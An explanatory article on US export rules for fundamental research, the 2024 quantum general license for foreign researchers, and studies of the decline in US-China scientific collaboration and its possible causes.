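American export rules do not cover the results of fundamental research, the kind scientists ordinarily publish, as long as the researchers have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. If they intend to publish what they learn, they can share it with a student or colleague of any nationality without a license.

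The exclusion has limits:

- It does not cover controlled know-how that a laboratory receives in order to do the research, such as a company's confidential design.
- It ends if a sponsor can veto publication. A short review to protect a patent or remove the sponsor's own secrets is acceptable.
- It applies to knowledge, not to objects. A sample chip is still an export when it goes abroad, even if a paper describes it in full.

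Funding rules can also stop research that export law permits. According to Kharon, a company that sells data on security risks, the Pentagon may no longer fund fundamental research involving any institution on its "Section 1286" list. The ban began with fiscal year 2026, and the list now names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. An American professor can still publish with a listed university but can't use Pentagon money for the project.

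### A Chinese student in an American quantum group

Wei, a hypothetical student, is a Chinese citizen with a degree from USTC, the listed university in Hefei. In 2026 she starts a doctorate in Colorado. Her research group is building a superconducting processor above the export threshold and publishes its results.

Wei needs a visa before any export rule applies, and an export license would not help her get one. Huber reports that the United States has refused visas to students because of their past associations or because they planned to study sensitive technologies.

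Once she arrives, the answer depends on what she sees and where it goes:

| What happens | Does export law require a license? |
|---|---|
| Wei helps design the group's own processor, which the group will describe in a paper | No |
| She operates the group's refrigerator | No |
| A company shows her a confidential design for a controlled amplifier | A general license covers it, with a yearly report |
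| The company shows the design to her French classmate | No |
| A chipmaker hires her to develop its most advanced transistors | Yes |
| She takes the amplifier design to Hefei on her laptop | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| She writes a paper with her former adviser at USTC, using results that both will publish | No |
| The group mails the adviser a sample chip | Yes, with a presumption of denial |

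The refrigerator stays in Colorado, and the controls on quantum know-how cover how to develop or produce such equipment, not how to run it. The laptop is different because the design goes to China, and the general license covers only sharing with people who are outside their home country.

A visitor who still works for USTC would be a harder case, because the general license excludes anyone restricted under BIS's end-user rules, which include the Entity List.

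### The quantum compromise of September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the general license in the same rule that put quantum computers and their components on the control list. Without it, American employers would have needed an individual license for each new researcher from China, Russia or another country of concern who worked with controlled quantum know-how. BIS wrote that this hardship would be "devastating" to progress in the field.

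It gave several reasons. Temporary residents earn more than half of the quantum-related degrees from American universities. Demand for quantum experts exceeds supply worldwide, and the United States does not train enough of its own. Companies abroad are becoming more attractive to these experts, partly because of uncertainty about American immigration policy. Important ideas also come from laboratories around the world, so the organizations that absorb them fastest have an advantage.

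Physics and optics societies had made much the same argument in the 2018 consultation. Schwarber reports that the National Venture Capital Association had described broad controls in general as "devastating."

In return, an employer that relies on the general license must report each covered person to BIS every year, with the details that a license application would normally contain. It must also tell BIS within 30 days of that person's job ending. If something in a report worries officials, they can require a license for that individual. The government can therefore see who is working on what without approving everyone in advance, though some researchers may not want their names in a security agency's files.

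Other technologies in the same rule got different treatment:

| Know-how | Staff from countries of concern who already had access in September 2024 | New staff from those countries |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | No license | General license, with yearly reports |
| Gate-all-around transistors | General license, with yearly reports | Individual license |
| 3D printing of metal parts | No license | Individual license |
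| Certain etching machines for chipmaking | No license | No license |

Chipmakers' most advanced processors use gate-all-around transistors, in which the part that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. BIS let chipmakers keep their current foreign staff because losing them could disrupt production and because companies already guard such secrets closely. But a company that wants to hire another Chinese expert has to apply for a license. BIS applied the usual requirement to 3D printing because, it explained, it lacked comparable information about that field. The leniency toward quantum research thus depended partly on how well the field had documented its need for foreigners.

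BIS sought public comment to help it decide whether to impose individual licenses later. It asked how many staff would need licenses if it withdrew the general license, which countries they came from, and whether employers would hire differently or move laboratories abroad. It also asked which controlled items people operated but did not develop, whether the controls would affect basic research meant for publication, and how else the government could protect national security.

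The comment period closed on November 5, 2024. CNAS asked for tighter deemed-export requirements two months later, but as of December 2026 no official summary of the comments or decision to withdraw the general license was publicly known.

### The decline in joint papers

*US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, covers more than 7 million papers on 74 critical technologies. American and Chinese scientists wrote more papers together each year until 2019, and fewer afterward. Nearly half of China's international collaborations included Americans in 2016, compared with slightly more than a quarter now.

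ASPI also measures "collaboration intensity", which allows for the growth of science in both countries:

intensity = joint papers / √(American papers × Chinese papers).

If Chinese output quadruples while American output stays the same, the number of joint papers has to double to keep the intensity of collaboration constant. By this measure, US-China collaboration has fallen almost to its 2005 level.

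ASPI attributes the fall to Western security policies, but the growth of Chinese science could also explain part of it. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) found that the share of China's papers with foreign co-authors in a large publication database fell from about 23 percent in 2018 to 18 percent in 2025. Yet the figures imply that the number of such papers rose from about 140,000 to 230,000 a year. The share fell because purely Chinese papers increased even faster.

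Something specific to the United States must also have been at work, because that explanation alone would have reduced China's share of papers with Americans and with Europeans at about the same rate. Scientific American reports that the share with American co-authors fell by 6.4 percentage points between 2017 and 2023, more than for any other country in the analysis. Research Information's *China “reshaping global research networks”* reports that China's ties with the United States have declined since 2019 while its ties with the EU have grown stronger.

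Wagner found that foreign co-authorship fell least in the fields closest to military use. The share of papers with a foreign co-author dropped by 3 to 6 points in fields such as computer science, physics and engineering, but by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. One would expect the opposite if security rules had driven scientists out of sensitive work. But the study counts all foreign partners together, so the share would stay the same if a Chinese physicist replaced an American co-author with an Italian one.

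Wagner also suggests that Chinese computer scientists changed their wording to avoid attention. In a preliminary sample of about 9,000 papers with Chinese authors, the term "facial recognition" disappeared after 2018, and "jamming" became half as common while its use rose worldwide. The evidence is weak because "face recognition" declined at the same rate in Chinese papers as elsewhere, and "drone", a term with clear military relevance, became seven times as common.

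Patents show a different pattern from papers. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared technologies affected by American restrictions with unaffected ones and found that American applications for Chinese patents fell by 12 to 40 percent more in the affected fields. This suggests that companies responded to the restrictions more than academics did, although a company may stop filing in China simply because it no longer expects to sell there.

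### Export controls, prosecutions, visas and the pandemic

Joint papers began to decline in 2019, the year after the Justice Department began its China Initiative in November 2018. The program was meant to catch economic spies, but according to ASPI it mainly prosecuted academics who had not disclosed Chinese ties in grant applications. Three later events cannot have started the decline. The pandemic stopped most travel in 2020, BIS listed the first Chinese quantum organizations in November 2021, and the chip rule came in October 2022, eight months after the Justice Department had ended the China Initiative.

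Papers often appear a year or more after the work behind them, so the chip and quantum controls cannot have started the decline. They may have deepened it, and earlier Entity List additions may have contributed. *A half-century of global collaboration in science and the 'Shrinking World'* (2022) likewise dates the downturn to around 2019 in most disciplines, and mentions American measures against technology transfer as a possible cause. It also cites a sharp fall in 2021 in the number of researchers with posts in both countries.

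The effects of visa restrictions and the pandemic are much harder to separate, because both kept Chinese researchers at home from 2020. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) reports that visas for Chinese students fell that year to a tenth of their earlier level. It attributes most of the 2021 drop in joint papers to fewer Chinese and Chinese-American scholars working with colleagues in China, but cannot establish how many stayed away because of travel bans, refused visas or fear of investigation.

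Governments also cut funding for joint research. ASPI reports that Britain's national research agency spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 and £400,000 in 2022. These cuts end projects even if they don't need an export license.

### AI, semiconductors and quantum research

Well before the chip controls, the United States and China were producing fewer joint AI papers than one would expect from how much each country published and collaborated. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) found this gap in papers from 2000 to 2021, and it became more significant over time. The number of joint papers still roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, according to Stanford figures in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), but it rose only 2.1 percent in the final year.

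The same work, which covers part of the period after the chip rule, found that the share of machine learning papers with authors from more than one country fell between 2020 and 2024, partly because US-China papers declined. But the period also includes the pandemic, visa limits and the end of the China Initiative, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of the chip controls. Some ties remained strong. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) found that in AI safety research, China had been the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans since 2017.

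The evidence on semiconductor research is thin. The National Science Board's *Semiconductor Research Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2025) counted 25,530 US-China papers from 2002 to 2023, far more than for any other pair of countries. NCSES's update, *International Collaboration in Semiconductor Research* (2026), counted nearly 27,000 through 2024. The difference implies at most about 1,500 joint papers in 2024, against an average of about 1,200 a year before that. However, database revisions could account for part of the difference, and the average includes the early 2000s, so it is a poor guide to the recent peak. Without yearly figures for the two countries, nobody can tell from these totals whether the 2022 rule reduced collaboration.

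American output of semiconductor papers fell by 31 percent between 2018 and 2023. Most of that period came before the chip rule, and the decline includes papers with no Chinese co-authors.

Erixon, Dugo and colleagues (2025) counted about 18,400 quantum research partnerships among 4,100 institutions from 2018 to 2024 in *Mapping the Quantum Ecosystems*. China had more partnerships than the United States, 4,914 compared with 3,842, but more of them were domestic. Its strongest foreign ties included those with Australia, Canada and Finland, which all sell or develop quantum technology. The study combines all seven years, so it can't show whether partnerships changed after the Entity List additions of 2021 or 2024.

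Chinese quantum research was already fairly closed when the September 2024 rule appeared. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Quantum?* (2024), published three days later, described the research as "notably insular", with few international co-authors. ITIF recommended targeted controls that would protect American advances without stopping the movement of people and ideas. The general license for quantum researchers fits this advice better than the presumption of denial for equipment does.

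### Listed universities

Comparing listed and unlisted universities would provide better evidence about export controls. Lu and Xiao (2025) took a step toward this in *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration*, which studies the "Seven Sons of National Defense", Chinese universities with long-standing links to the defense industry. Among about 350,000 joint papers, they found that work with American institutions grew from 2007 to 2019 and then declined, while work with other countries and within China kept growing through 2023.

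The pandemic alone can't explain this difference, because it disrupted travel to both France and the United States. But the Entity List may not explain it either. Lu and Xiao date the listing of two universities in Harbin to May 2019, but BIS announced it in May 2020, after the decline had begun. BIS had listed two others, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, in 2001, and American work with the group grew for more than a decade afterward.

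Lu and Xiao note that the United States also increasingly refused visas to students and staff from these seven universities. They call their results preliminary and have not estimated how much of the decline the listings caused. To do so, they would need to compare them with similar Chinese universities that BIS had not listed and whose students could still get visas.

### Scientists who changed topics or left

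*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study of individual scientists. It compares 6,926 scientists in the United States who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign partners were all from other countries. The two groups looked alike before 2019.

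Afterward, scientists with Chinese partners received 17.5 percent less federal research money a year than the other group and were more likely to move to new topics. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of them were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the other group. Scientists of Asian descent made up 56 percent of those with Chinese partners but 64 percent of those in that group who stopped publishing.

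Changing topics helped some scientists keep their funding, but not those in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and digital hardware. Li and colleagues cite Gang Chen, an MIT professor who moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics. Prosecutors had charged Chen under the China Initiative in 2021 and dropped the case a year later.

The study measures US-China tensions in general after 2019, not export controls. Federal agencies decide on grants, and BIS has no part in that. The pandemic affected both groups, but it may have hurt scientists with Chinese partners more because China kept its borders closed longer than most countries.

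Researchers who leave the United States take their knowledge with them. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced people who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 1980 and 2019 and kept publishing. About 10 percent left within five years and 25 percent within 15. Almost a third of those in quantum science left within 15 years, as did between 20 and 30 percent of those in semiconductors and AI.

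Most graduates who left did not go to China. About half of the recent graduates who left within five years went to Asia, and China received about 40 percent of those who went to East and South Asia. Counting those who stayed, only about 2 percent of recent graduates were in China after five years.

The United States continued to benefit from the work of researchers who left. American patents accounted for 70 percent of the patent citations to research they had published before leaving, and 50 percent of the citations to their later research. Their new home country's share rose from 2 to 10 percent. These figures cover commercial inventions and show little about what a foreign military might learn. Researchers have left at stable rates for decades, and the data end too early to show any effect of the 2024 quantum rule.

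### Did collaboration help the Chinese military?

Supporters of limits on research collaboration argue that collaboration gave China military knowledge that Western taxpayers had paid for. ASPI says its 2018 report found Australian universities working with the Chinese military, often through universities that seemed civilian, and with Australian government grants. In *Moving beyond “dual use”*, Walker-Munro (2025) adds that most quantum research happens in universities, which rarely have strong security practices, while states are willing to use espionage to catch up. Walker-Munro thinks the dual-use label doesn't help, because every branch of quantum technology has some military or intelligence use.

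According to Huber, many Chinese physicists worked under Jianwei Pan at Heidelberg University in Germany, then moved to USTC with support from Chinese talent programs and took their laboratory equipment with them. Their work at Heidelberg reportedly played a major part in building USTC's expertise in cold atoms, which are central to the gravimeters and accelerometers that interest navies.

Export controls might have kept the equipment in Germany, but they would hardly have affected the people. Huber thinks visa limits, closer checks on grants and penalties for joining talent programs could have prevented the transfer. The American quantum rules deny Chinese laboratories equipment that Huber expects China to replace within years, but the general license lets Chinese researchers learn how to build it.

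The Heidelberg case shows that expertise moved, but not that the Chinese military gained a weapon from it. An assessment of the general license should consider both the chance that these researchers might go home and the use American laboratories make of their skills while they stay.

### Losing sight of Chinese research

Huber objects to cutting ties mainly because knowledge now flows in both directions. When China was far behind, an American physicist had little to learn from a visit to Hefei. Today Chinese groups do some of the world's best quantum research, and Times Higher Education's *Will the US meltdown propel China into global scientific leadership?* reports that Chinese scientists lead 45 percent of the remaining US-China collaborations.

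Western quantum researchers have told Huber that China's quantum sector is already a "black box". The language barrier and the speed of the field are part of the reason. China has also broadened its definition of state secrets and restricted travel by some state employees. Even leading groups at USTC often have only Chinese members and partners. Only about 900 Americans were studying in China in 2024, so few are there to see the work.

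Huber suggests sending more Western students and researchers to Chinese laboratories, so that the West learns more from China as well as restricting what it teaches China. Huber admits that China might not allow this in the fields where it leads. Without such contacts, American officials would have to rely more on published papers, company announcements and spies to find out whether Chinese laboratories can already make what the United States refuses to sell them.
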